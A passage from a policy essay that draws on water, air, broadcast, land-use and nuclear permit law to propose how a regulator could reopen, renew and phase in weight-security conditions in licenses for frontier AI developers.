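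Having too few assessors would cause a different problem. Existing very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for a client, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. If only one IVO qualified, the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke its license, even if its methods were outdated. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would at least reveal a shortage.

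Changing who selects and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accuracy. The auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

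Congress could copy much of this by charging developers a fee, having the Under Secretary assign IVOs, and having government testers repeat some of the IVOs' work. An attack on a developer's defenses is harder to repeat than a reading from a smokestack, so the checks would be less conclusive. With only two or three IVOs, random assignment would make little difference, so the Under Secretary could rotate them every three years instead. Each rotation would let more people learn how a developer protects its weights, which is a reason not to rotate every year.

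The government would need its own experts even if private assessors did most of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight-control software involved in the crashes until after the first one. IVOs would be more independent than a manufacturer's own staff, but an Under Secretary who could not test a model's defenses would have similar trouble telling when an IVO's methods had become obsolete. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. The broader draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the center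 through fiscal 2029.

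## Reopening a single license

An assessor or government tester may find a weakness at only one developer, whose license still has two years to run. To address it without imposing a new rule on every license holder, the regulator needs a reopener, a clause that lets it change a license before expiry if a listed event occurs. But an official who can reopen a company's license at any time can also threaten to do so whenever that company becomes inconvenient, so the grounds, scope and timing of the power matter as much as its existence.

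### Water permits: a list of grounds

The regulator "shall not modify" a Clean Water Act permit before it expires unless there is a cause on a fixed list. The list, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), has more than a dozen entries, such as a substantial alteration of the plant or a technical mistake in the permit. When there is a cause, the regulator reopens only the affected conditions, and it must normally publish a draft and take comments. With the holder's consent, it can skip the draft and comments for a few minor changes, such as moving an interim deadline by up to 120 days.

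New information is a valid cause only if it was unavailable when the regulator issued the permit and would have justified different terms at that time. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so an agency cannot create cause by rewriting its guidance. The test would need adjusting for AI. If someone invents an attack a year after the regulator issues a license, the developer could argue that there was nothing to know about it then. A drafter should instead make the test whether the new facts would lead to different terms under the standards the regulator originally applied.

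When a national standard becomes stricter, the regulator can usually reopen a water permit only if the holder asks within 90 days, so a plant can often keep its old limits until renewal. But if a new standard for a toxic pollutant is stricter than the permit, the regulator must start proceedings to change the permit. AI licenses should follow the toxic pollutant rule for weight security, because nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights.

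Water permits sometimes limit an indicator, which is a pollutant or other measure that stands in for the one regulators care about. Such a permit must include a reopener, a clause that lets regulators change the limit if it stops protecting the water. The simulated attack in the weight-security condition is also an indicator, because passing it stands in for resisting real thieves. A license that relies on this test should let the regulator reopen the condition if a developer passes but its weights are stolen anyway.

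Reopening a license can also help its holder. If a permit writer bases a case-by-case limit on a particular treatment, and a plant installs and properly runs that treatment but still can't meet the limit, the regulator may relax the limit to the level the plant achieves. An AI developer whose required monitoring system detects intruders in 14 hours instead of the promised 12 should have a similar option, as long as its security stays above the statutory minimum.

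### Air permits: deadlines for the regulator

Air operating permits must list the circumstances in which the regulator will reopen them. The federal rules, also in the eCFR, require reopening if the permit contains a material mistake or was based on inaccurate statements. The regulator must also reopen a major plant's permit when a new requirement starts to apply to the plant and the permit has at least three years left. It must finish that reopening within 18 months after the requirement is issued.

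Suppose an air permit runs for 60 months, and in month 20 the agency issues a requirement that takes effect immediately. The permit has 40 months left, which is more than the three-year cutoff, so the regulator must update it within 18 months, by month 38. If the agency issues the requirement in month 30, the update can wait for renewal. That delay is less harmful than it may seem, because an air operating permit mostly collects duties that bind the plant anyway. In an AI license, though, a weight-security condition may be the only source of the developer's duty. A three-year cutoff would also excuse the regulator from updating a three-year license from its second day onward. An AI statute could keep a cutoff but let a change wait for renewal only if the license expires within, say, four months.

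The regulator must warn the plant 30 days before reopening its permit, or less in an emergency, and may revise only the parts it has cause to reopen. It then follows the same procedure as for a new permit, with at least 30 days of public comment. If a state will not act, the EPA can order it to reopen the permit and can eventually revise the permit directly, but the successive 90-day steps can take nine months. Congress could give a second security agency the same power over an AI regulator that fails to act, with steps of two or three weeks.

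### Broadcast licenses: a limit on the size of the change

Section 316 of the Communications Act has no comparable list of causes. The U.S. Code's *Modification by Commission of station licenses or construction permits* lets the FCC modify any station license if it judges that the change will promote the public interest. The FCC must first give the holder written reasons and at least 30 days to protest, or less where safety of life or property is involved. Other license holders may protest if they believe the change would modify their licenses too. In any hearing on the holder's own license, the FCC has the burden of proof.

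Before 1983, a license holder could insist on a public hearing, but Congress replaced that right with a right to protest to the agency that proposed the change. In 2020, the FCC proposed to move satellite operators out of part of their frequency band, and four companies protested. The commissioners unanimously rejected the protest, according to Via Satellite's *FCC Rejects Satellite Operators' C-Band Protest* (2020).

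The FCC can use section 316 against a single company that has not asked for a change. In *Peoples Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1953), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order moving a television station from channel 4 to channel 8. The FCC can also use section 316 to benefit a company. It modified Dish Network's licenses to allow a ground-based wireless service, and in *NTCH, Inc. v. FCC* (2020) the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenger's argument that section 316 did not permit this. An AI regulator should have to justify loosening one developer's license as fully as tightening it.

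The main limit comes from the word "modify." In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the power to modify a requirement that telephone companies file their rates did not include the power to abolish it. Judge Rogers's opinion in *Community Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) considered the same limit for licenses. The FCC had ordered television stations to switch from analog to digital and gave existing stations a second channel for a transition of about ten years. The court found no "fundamental change," because the stations would provide "essentially the same services." The case was fairly easy because the companies that raised this objection wanted a second channel for themselves and were not resisting the new technology.

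Judge Katsas's opinion in *PSSI Global Services, L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2020) shows how much the FCC can take away from a license holder. To make room for 5G phones, the FCC had cut the satellite operators' band from 500 megahertz to 200. Three small operators argued that losing 60 percent was a fundamental change. The court disagreed because the evidence showed that 200 megahertz would cover their current and likely future customers. The three operators provided little or no service in the United States, and seven of the eight operators in the band had told the FCC they could fit all their services into 200 megahertz.

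In 2020 the FCC also cut a band reserved for communication between vehicles from 75 megahertz to 30. Judge Walker upheld the cut in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), explaining that the FCC may make a license holder buy new technology so long as the holder can still provide essentially the same services. He added that the FCC could not have granted the whole band one day and arbitrarily withdrawn it the next.

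The satellite operators now face another reduction. In July, the FCC adopted *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), which includes a new order of proposed modification. The decision opens 160 megahertz of that band to wireless companies, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026). Because the 2020 order had left satellites only 200 megahertz, the FCC may need stronger evidence this time that the operators can continue to operate as before.

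Under this test, an AI regulator could cut the number of employees who can copy a model's weights from forty to five, if five were enough to keep the model running. It could not order offline storage for a model that customers use over the internet. The test protects the developer's service but doesn't cap the cost of complying, since the switch to digital television required massive investment. The test is also less settled than it looks, because the courts in *Community Television* and *PSSI* reviewed the FCC's reading of the statute under the deference that *Loper Bright* ended. Congress should therefore write the limit into an AI statute. It should also list the triggers for reopening a license, because section 316 lets the FCC act at almost any time and for almost any reason within that limit.

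### Land-use permits: findings that support the change

A conditional use permit allows a use, such as a bar near houses, that zoning permits only on terms set for the particular site. Local codes commonly let officials change or revoke the permit if the owner obtained it by fraud, broke its conditions or created a nuisance. In *O'Hagen v. Board of Zoning Adjustment* (1971), the California Court of Appeal held that once an owner has relied on a permit, officials can revoke it only for a breach of its reasonable conditions or a compelling public necessity.

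California courts also require written findings. In *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974), the California Supreme Court set aside the county's decision to exempt a proposed mobile home park from its zoning rules. The court held that an agency's findings must "bridge the analytic gap between the raw evidence and ultimate decision." The county had described the site in detail but had not shown how it differed from neighboring land, and such a difference was the legal ground for an exception.

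An AI regulator could pass this test with a finding like this: "The intruder used an engineer's account with permission to copy weights. Forty accounts have that permission, and twenty-eight of them have no logged use of it this year. Removing the permission from those twenty-eight would leave twelve accounts that an intruder could use to copy weights." The developer can check each statement and dispute any that are wrong. The regulator would fail the test if it wrote instead that "in light of recent events, the holder's access controls are no longer adequate."

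### Treating similar developers alike

The leading case on unequal treatment of license holders is *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965). The FCC had refused to renew a Florida radio station's license because its owners had produced rigged television quiz shows, but it had renewed the licenses of NBC, the network that broadcast the shows. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back and required the FCC to explain why the factual differences between the two companies mattered to the purposes of the Communications Act, not just list them.

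That requirement is particularly useful in an industry with four license holders, because no two will have the same model, data centers or staff, and a regulator can always find a difference between them. If it reopens one developer's license after a theft and spares another, it may rely on the fact that the second keeps its weights inside protected chips, but not on the second's larger revenue, which does not protect the weights from theft. If all four have the same weakness, the regulator should normally write a rule.

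*Melody Music* allows a regulator to treat similar developers differently if it explains why. Developers cannot check that explanation against their rivals' security files, so a statute could let a security-cleared inspector outside the licensing office compare the files and report whether the differences the regulator cites are real.

### A reopener for the weight-security condition

The following clause combines the list of grounds in water permits, the deadlines in air permits and the burden of proof in section 316.

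1. *Grounds.* The regulator may change the weight-security terms of a single license only if a trigger in the table below has occurred.
2. *Notice.* Within 30 days of receiving evidence of a trigger, the regulator shall send the holder the proposed change, the evidence and its reasons. After 30 days it may no longer use that event as a trigger.
3. *Decision.* The holder has 20 days to respond. The regulator shall decide within 20 days after that period ends, or the proposal lapses. A change takes effect at least 14 days after the decision.
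4. *Scope.* The change may address only the risk that the trigger revealed. The holder must remain able to provide essentially the same services.
5. *Proof.* The regulator must show that the trigger occurred, that the risk exists at this holder and that the change would reduce it. A holder that prefers another measure must show that it works as well. If a holder refuses to answer questions about its systems, the regulator may assume that the weakness exists.
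6. *Comparison.* The regulator shall explain in writing why it is or is not proposing the same change for each other holder.

| Trigger | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Someone steals weights from any licensed developer | A forensic report identifying the method, and proof that this holder has the same weakness |
| The holder's model passes a published test of a listed dangerous capability, such as breaking into a simulated company network unaided | Two passes under the published protocol, supervised by different government teams |
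| Someone publishes a method that defeats a safeguard named in the license | Government testers reproduce it on a copy of the holder's setup, within a published budget |
| The holder's application misstated an important fact about its security | A document or test result that contradicts the application |

The capability test belongs on the list because a more dangerous model is worth more to thieves and does more harm once stolen, even if its defenses have not changed. The regulator must publish the test before using it. Otherwise, the regulator could design a test that only a disfavored company's model would pass.

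The 30-day limit in paragraph 2 keeps the regulator from holding back an incident to use as leverage a year later. A slow regulator may also lose the chance to correct a real weakness by reopening the license, although it could still write a rule or act at renewal. Paragraph 5 divides the burden of proof because the regulator chose to reopen the license, but the developer knows far more about its own systems.

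Congress could bar the regulator from reconsidering some subjects even after a trigger reopens a license. Under the federal hazardous-waste rules on FindLaw, a regulator changing a permit may not reconsider whether the site is suitable unless new information or standards reveal a previously unknown threat. An AI license could protect the developer's choice of data center in the same way, since moving a data center is far more expensive than removing an account.

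### One theft, day by day

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, hold licenses. An intruder copies part of A's weights through a remote-maintenance tool that A bought from a software supplier. The regulator reopens A's license and must decide what to do about the other three.

- *Day 0:* The regulator receives A's forensic report, which identifies the tool.
- *Day 3:* It asks B, C and D whether they use the tool and what it can reach.
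- *Day 10:* B answers that the supplier and forty of its own employees can reach its weights through the tool. C uses it only on machines that hold no weights. D does not use it.
- *Day 16:* Government testers build a copy of B's setup and repeat the attack. They reach the weights in three of five attempts.
- *Day 18:* The regulator sends B a notice proposing to end the supplier's access and limit the tool to five employees. It attaches the test results and explains why it is not reopening the licenses of C and D.
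- *Day 38:* B accepts the ban on the supplier but objects to the number. Its logs show that eleven engineers made urgent repairs through the tool in the past three months. It proposes twelve accounts, with a second employee approving every session.
- *Day 45:* The testers attack a copy of B's proposed arrangement five times and fail.
- *Day 52:* The regulator adopts B's version and publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
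- *Day 66:* The new terms take effect.

The written exchange produced a better number than the regulator's own, without a trial-type hearing. The regulator could not have used the theft as grounds to make B buy protected chips for an unrelated risk or to rewrite B's reporting duties.

B's weights would remain exposed for up to 66 days if B did nothing. But B would learn of the danger from the question on day 3, and most developers would cut off the supplier at once. If B refused, the regulator would need a separate emergency power to suspend access the same day.

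### Catch-all triggers and surprises

A fifth trigger in the table, "new information that warrants a change," would resemble language in real permit rules. The eCFR's *Permit modification*, part of the federal rules for underground injection wells, allows changes "for the following causes only." One cause is that the official has received information "which warrants a modified permit," and the official decides what warrants one.

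With that trigger, the regulator could have reopened B's license on day 1 by citing a newspaper article about careless suppliers, without a forensic report or a successful test. The 30-day limit would barely constrain the regulator, because another article would restart the clock. The regulator could also wait until B's chief executive criticized the administration and then find some new information that week. B would still receive notice and a chance to respond, but it would have little to dispute, since almost any fact can warrant a change in somebody's opinion.

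A closed list has the opposite weakness, because it can omit a real danger. Suppose researchers discover that an outsider can reconstruct a model's weights by sending it millions of carefully chosen questions. Nobody has stolen anything yet, the model has passed no new capability test, and the method defeats no safeguard named in the license, which never addressed it. Under the four triggers, the regulator could not change the license of the one developer whose system allows so many questions. It would have to write a rule for an industry that mostly does not have the problem, wait for renewal, or stretch its emergency power to cover a danger that might be months away.

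The water rules suggest a compromise in which new information can justify reopening a license but is defined narrowly. The AI regulator could act on an unlisted event if it showed that the facts were unavailable when it issued the license, that they would have changed the terms under the standards it applied then, and that they did not come from its own revised guidance or test methods. Another agency with security expertise would have to agree in writing, and the change would expire after six months unless the regulator had added the event to the list by rule. For the reconstruction attack, the regulator could temporarily cap questions and would have six months to write a proper trigger.

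This still leaves some discretion, because two agencies could agree on a weak case. The regulator should therefore report each use to Congress. If there is only one use in three years, the list is probably working. Five in a year would suggest that officials are avoiding the list or that it badly needs revision.

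## Expiry, renewal and protection for those who relied on the old terms

A regulator that has no trigger for reopening a license can still change the terms when the license expires, without waiting for a theft or a failed test. The developer knows the expiry date from the start. A short term keeps the weight-security condition current but gives the developer less time to recover what it spent on compliance. Most licensing systems reduce that loss by protecting companies that invested under the old terms, but each protection keeps some outdated requirements in force longer.

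### Terms of five and eight years

Under the Clean Water Act, a discharge permit lasts at most five years. Broadcast licenses lasted three years until 1981, when Congress allowed five for television and seven for radio, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Since 1996, both can last up to eight years.

When a water permit expires, the regulator rewrites its limits to reflect current national guidelines and water quality standards, and rarely questions whether the plant may keep operating. By contrast, when a broadcast license expires, the FCC reviews how the station behaved. The FCC doesn't need renewal to update the technical rules that bind the station, because they are in regulations it can amend at any time. Water permits are therefore the better model for using renewal to update the terms of an AI license.

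Late renewals can defeat that plan. A plant must apply for renewal at least 180 days before its permit expires. If the application is complete but the regulator hasn't decided by the expiry date, the old permit stays in force, as EPA's *NPDES Program Management and Oversight* explains. Broadcasters have the same protection, because the U.S. Code requires the FCC to "continue such license in effect" until it makes a final decision. Like section 558(c) of the APA, these provisions protect holders from a slow agency, but they also let a plant that expects stricter limits benefit from delay.

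Regulators often renew permits late. The EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024) lists 9,369 backlogged permits among the 42,608 that states had issued to individual facilities as of October 1, 2024, or 22 percent. Of the 764 permits that the EPA had issued itself, 252 were backlogged, or 33 percent. The states' rates range from 1 percent in Indiana (10 of 1,132 permits) to 81 percent in Wisconsin (982 of 1,217) and 82 percent in Colorado (299 of 365). All three states work under the same five-year limit, so much of the difference probably comes from staffing and management.

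These figures undercount the expired permits still in force, because EPA's *NPDES Permit Status Reports* counts a permit as backlogged only if the regulator has not reissued it 180 days after expiry. An archived EPA page counted permits as backlogged from the day they expired, and described a goal of keeping 90 percent of permits current. In Oregon, only 137 of 310 individual permits (44 percent) were current in December 2025, according to DEQ, the state's environmental agency. Regulators would have reissued some expired permits unchanged, but nobody can tell which ones until regulators review them.

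### What a holder must show to renew

Until the mid-1990s, a company that wanted a broadcaster's frequency could apply for it when the license came up for renewal, and the FCC would hold a hearing to compare the applicant with the incumbent. Central Florida Enterprises used this process to challenge Cowles, which ran Channel 2 in Daytona Beach. The FCC renewed Cowles's license even though Central ranked ahead on some of the agency's own criteria, such as diversity of media ownership. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit vacated the decision because the FCC had not adequately justified its preference for Cowles.

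The FCC then renewed the license again under a new policy. A station with a good record would earn a "renewal expectancy," a credit in the comparison with challengers that grew with the quality of its past service. According to the communications lawyers Tollin and Kirk, a station earned it by providing meritorious service without serious deficiencies. The D.C. Circuit accepted this policy in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). A challenger could offer only promises, while the existing holder had a record, and a station that expected to lose its license would have little reason to invest in better programs. But the judges were still troubled that the FCC had never refused to renew a television license after such a comparison. Two years later, in *Committee for Community Access*, Judge Mikva recalled that the court had for years urged the FCC to put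 "some bite" into these hearings.

Congress ended the comparisons in 1996. Section 309(k) of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, now requires the FCC to renew a broadcast license if, during the previous term, the station served the public interest and committed no serious violations, nor other violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse. The FCC may not consider whether another applicant would do better. If a station fails the test, the FCC can still renew its license with conditions or for a shorter term. It may refuse only after offering a hearing and finding that no mitigating factor justifies a lighter penalty.

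This test greatly reduced the FCC's discretion. An official who compares two applicants on several loosely defined qualities can nearly always find a reason to prefer either one, but a finding that a station broke a rule needs evidence. The phrase "served the public interest" is still vague, but the FCC can no longer use it to choose between applicants.

The test in section 309(k) also covers only past performance. An AI developer that had faithfully used an obsolete encryption method for three years would pass a similar test, and a right to renew on the same terms would let it use that method for three more. An AI statute can avoid this by giving a compliant holder a right to a new license but not to its old terms.

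Courts sometimes protect a holder even after its permit has expired. *Goat Hill Tavern v. City of Costa Mesa* (1992) concerned a bar that had been open for more than 35 years. The owner needed a conditional use permit after adding a game room, and the city granted one for a limited time. When the permit expired, the city blamed the tavern for noise and disorder in the neighborhood and refused to renew the permit, which would have closed the whole business. The California Court of Appeal held that the owner had a fundamental vested right to keep operating. The trial judge had therefore been right to weigh the evidence without deferring to the city, and the court upheld the ruling in the tavern's favor.

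The facts were unusual because the tavern was older than the permit requirement. California law also does not bind a federal agency. But a developer that had served millions of customers through several license terms would make a similar argument. Section 304 of the Communications Act addresses such claims by requiring each applicant for a station license to waive any claim to a frequency based on past use. An AI statute could require applicants to waive any claim to keep their old security terms.

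### What it costs to protect reliance

The permit shield gives a company some certainty during the permit's term. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Train* (1977), the Supreme Court explained that the Clean Water Act's shield protects holders from changes in regulations during that period and spares them from having to argue in an enforcement case about whether their permits are strict enough. The Act makes an exception for certain standards on toxic pollutants, and courts also require permit holders to be candid with the regulator. In *Southern Appalachian Mountain Stewards v. A & G Coal Corp.* (2014), the Fourth Circuit denied the shield to a mining company that discharged selenium after failing to tell the regulator whether its wastewater would contain any.

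The public accepts weaker protection for up to five years in exchange for this certainty. If the regulator is late with the renewal, the old permit continues to shield its holder, which makes the exchange much worse for the public.

In land-use law, an owner's protection against new rules depends on how far the project has gone. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a company had county approval for its subdivision and a grading permit, and had spent more than $2 million on work such as streets and storm drains. A new coastal law then required another permit. The company had no building permits yet, and the California Supreme Court held that it had no vested right to finish under the old rules. An owner acquires that right only by doing substantial work and incurring substantial liabilities in good-faith reliance on a government permit, which usually must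 be a building permit.

Under *Avco*, most projects remain subject to new laws until late in their development, but anyone who must build streets before houses faces a heavy risk. In 1979 California responded by authorizing development agreements, contracts in which a local government freezes its rules for a project for a stated period. The developer often provides roads, parks or other public benefits in return, but residents may have to live with outdated rules until the contract ends. An AI regulator that signed such agreements would be trading exemptions from future security rules for other benefits, and the largest AI developers could offer the most.

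Landowners receive an even firmer promise under the Endangered Species Act. An owner whose project will harm a protected species can get a permit by carrying out a habitat conservation plan, which sometimes lasts decades. Under the "No Surprises" rule of 1998, if an unforeseen event threatens the species, the government may not demand more land, water or money from an owner who is following the plan. It has to find the extra protection elsewhere or, as a last resort, revoke the permit. If the plan covers the event, such as a fire, the owner must take the steps it prescribes.

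The promise probably attracted landowners, although the government was also promoting the plans in other ways. Officials approved 14 plans in the program's first ten years, and the total had passed 200 by 1997, three years after the government first announced the policy. If the science behind a plan proves wrong, most of the loss falls on the species or the taxpayer.

Surprises are normal in weight security because attackers look for methods nobody has planned for. A No Surprises promise would move the risk of each new attack from the developer to everyone else. The regulator could safely make such a promise only about matters largely unrelated to attackers' methods, such as the format of a yearly report.

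### Old power plants and the rule against weaker terms

Grandfathering, which exempts existing operations from a new requirement, can be reasonable when the alternative would disrupt a useful service. The FCC's 1975 ownership rule let most existing combinations of newspapers and broadcast stations continue. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the FCC's reasoning that breaking them all up would cause hardship and that new owners might not serve the public as well.

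The exemption for old power plants was much more harmful. The Clean Air Act spared many existing plants from modern controls until their owners modified them, and Congress expected those plants to close eventually. Many owners kept them running for decades, partly because a replacement would have had to meet the stricter rules. They also fought the EPA over which repairs counted as modifications.

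The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The exemption does not explain the whole difference, because older plants would have been dirtier anyway. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, tried to isolate the exemption's effect using data on 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that stricter rules for new plants kept old equipment in use longer, but found no significant effect on total emissions. However, their data end before many of the plants that later stayed open too long were due to retire.

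An AI regulator would repeat the mistake if it applied a new security rule only to models trained after a certain date. The weights of older models would remain less secure, and developers would have a reason to keep selling those models because they cost less to protect.

The Clean Water Act also has an anti-backsliding rule, under which a renewed permit generally may not contain weaker limits than the old one. A regulator can relax a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if the old limit rested on a technical mistake, or if new information, defined as narrowly as for reopening a permit, would have justified a weaker limit at the time. Even then, the new limit must meet current national guidelines and not cause a violation of water quality standards.

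This rule prevents a lenient administration from loosening every permit as it comes up for renewal. But a regulator that cannot easily relax a limit has a reason to avoid setting a strict one while the evidence is uncertain. If applied word for word to an AI license, the rule could even keep an encryption method in place after attackers had learned to break it. An AI statute should instead require that the new terms as a whole stop at least the same class of attackers as the old ones. It should allow an exception once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous capabilities, because stealing the licensed one would then add little to the danger.

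### The nuclear backfit rule

Nuclear regulators have faced the same conflict between updating requirements and protecting those who relied on the old ones, with more at stake on both sides. At first they gave reliance little weight. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court observed that a company built a reactor "at its own risk" and might never receive a license to operate it. Once a reactor is licensed, however, its owner has some protection from new requirements.

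A backfit is a change that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires in the design, equipment or procedures of a plant it has already licensed. The definition in eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* includes changes that result from a new staff interpretation of an existing regulation, so the NRC cannot avoid the rule's requirements by presenting a new demand as a clarification.

Judge Mikva recounted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) that the NRC's first backfit rule, from 1970, satisfied almost nobody. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider improvements to older plants. The NRC's own reform task force later reported that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and possibly made some plants less safe. GAO auditors found that separate groups of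 NRC staff had raised concerns that utilities thought they had to satisfy to get permission to operate. The NRC had not analyzed the costs and benefits of the resulting changes in detail.

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that set a cost-benefit test with exceptions for safety, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. The NRC told the D.C. Circuit that it would ignore cost when enforcing adequate protection, but not when deciding how much protection was adequate. The court held that the NRC could not consider cost at either stage, called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and vacated all of it.

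Under the revised rule of 1988, the NRC must require any change a plant needs to provide adequate protection, whatever the cost. The NRC also skips the cost-benefit test that it applies to other changes when it redefines adequate protection or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements. It must document its reasons for using any of these exceptions, although in an urgent case it may do so afterward.

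For any other change, the NRC must find that the plant would become substantially safer overall and that the improvement justifies the direct and indirect costs. In its written analysis, the NRC considers factors such as the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, the plant's age and design, and whether added complexity would create new risks. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the owner can ordinarily choose among them.

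The first tier also excludes arguments about a plant's usefulness. Mikva quoted a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed." The FRONTIER Act's benchmark, by contrast, would let a model's expected benefits offset its catastrophic risk.

Much of the regulator's discretion lies in choosing the tier. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again and asked for "objective criteria" to separate the two tiers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revised rule anyway in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (Mikva, 1989), but left the group free to challenge particular decisions.

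Later cases show why the group wanted clearer criteria. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American reactor operators to prepare for a long loss of power and classified this as necessary for adequate protection. It ordered better instruments for spent fuel pools the same day, but exempted that order from the backfit rule. In 2015 NRC staff used the compliance exception to demand changes at two Illinois plants. The owner, Exelon, appealed within the agency and won the next year, partly because the staff had earlier approved the arrangements they now called a violation.

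### Longer terms for reactors

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the 553-page proposal that followed on July 1, 2026. The proposal would allow renewed operating licenses to last 40 years instead of 20, and reactor manufacturing licenses 40 years instead of 15. The NRC could also no longer cite "increased standardization" as a reason for changing design information it had already certified.

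Comments were due by August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reported in October that a separate rule was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC completed under the order. That rule lets applicants use test data from government reactor programs. As of mid-July 2026, section 50.109 still contained both tiers.

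Forty years would be far too long for an AI license. The NRC justifies the longer renewals by owners' success in finding and repairing the effects of aging, but the security of model weights can fail because attackers improve, even if the developer's equipment hasn't changed. The NRC also relies on its power to impose new safety requirements during the term.

The proposal for early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there, is more useful. The permits would no longer have a fixed expiry date, but the NRC would treat time-sensitive findings, such as those on earthquakes and nearby population, as settled for only 20 years unless the holder updated them. An AI license could likewise last longer than the test results that support it. For example, a developer with a three-year license might have to repeat the simulated attack every year.

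### A term, a tier and a phase-in for model weights

Three years is a reasonable term for a license containing the weight-security condition. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would double ten times in that period, so urgent changes should never wait for renewal and can instead be made through the technical annex and the reopener. Renewal lets the regulator examine the whole system, including amendments that made sense separately but work badly together. A one-year term would keep a small office constantly busy with renewals and leave developers unsure whether a large investment would still count the next year.

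All licenses should expire on the same date. The regulator could then compare four security systems at the same time, and no developer would face stricter terms before its rivals just because its license expired first. Each developer would apply for renewal nine months before expiry. A developer with no serious violations and no pattern of smaller ones would have a right to a new license on the terms then in force for new applicants.

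If the regulator had not decided on renewal by the expiry date, the developer could keep operating. After 60 days, the terms for new applicants would replace its old general terms, but any stricter terms the regulator had imposed on that developer alone would continue. The developer would therefore gain nothing from a late decision, and the regulator could not use the delay to shut it down.

The tiers should depend on the minimum class of attacker that every license holder must withstand, such as a criminal group with $1 million to spend. When the regulator proposed a new safeguard, government testers would attack a copy of the developer's systems several times on that budget, with and without the safeguard. If they succeeded only without it, the safeguard would belong in the first tier and the developer could not object to the cost. This dividing line is more objective than the NRC's, because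 nobody can test a reactor by causing a meltdown. A few attacks could still give the wrong result, so the developer should be able to request another round by a different team.

Any other safeguard would have to pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose a developer can already withstand the minimum attacker but still faces a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, which a new monitoring system would reduce to 1.5 percent. Under the earlier example's ceiling of $20 million per percentage point, the regulator could require the system if it cost $8 million a year ($16 million per point) but not if it cost $12 million ($24 million per point).

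The regulator could get around this test by redefining the minimum attacker. If it replaced the criminal group with a foreign intelligence service, many expensive safeguards would move into the first tier at once. The statute should therefore allow such a change only by a rule that applies to every holder and is adopted after public comment.

The phase-in should reflect both the danger of waiting and the time that engineers need to make the change safely:

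| Change | Tier | Time to comply | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an encryption method that the minimum attacker can break | First | 30 days for weights in use, 90 days for archived copies | A thief could read any copy, but rushed work on archives could destroy them |
| Close a remote-access route that testers used to reach the weights | First | Immediately if another route exists, otherwise 14 days | The developer can usually close it without buying equipment |
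| Add monitoring that passes the cost-benefit test | Second | 6 months | Staff need time to install it and reduce false alarms |
| Move weights into protected chips when existing defenses already stop the minimum attacker | Second | 18 months | The hardware is expensive and may be scarce |

A developer that could not meet a first-tier deadline would have to disconnect the affected systems until it could. For a second-tier change, the regulator could grant up to 12 more months to a developer that had recently bought equipment with the regulator's approval, so that it could recover some of its investment without getting a permanent exemption. The extension should end on a fixed date, whether or not the developer modified the model. Owners of old power plants could keep their exemption by avoiding major modifications, and a fixed date would keep AI developers from having a similar reason to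 put off improvements.

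## Suspending a model in an emergency

Reopening one developer's license takes about two months, but an intruder may need only hours to copy a model's weights. A regulator that learns of a break-in in progress needs the power to make the developer disconnect its systems at once, before hearing its objections. But a regulator acting on weak grounds could use the same power to take a company's main product off the market before anyone outside the government had seen the evidence.

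### When the hearing can come later

In an emergency, the government may act before holding the hearing that due process normally requires. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a coal mine at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger. Congress had been thinking of disasters like the 1972 collapse of a coal-waste dam near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people.

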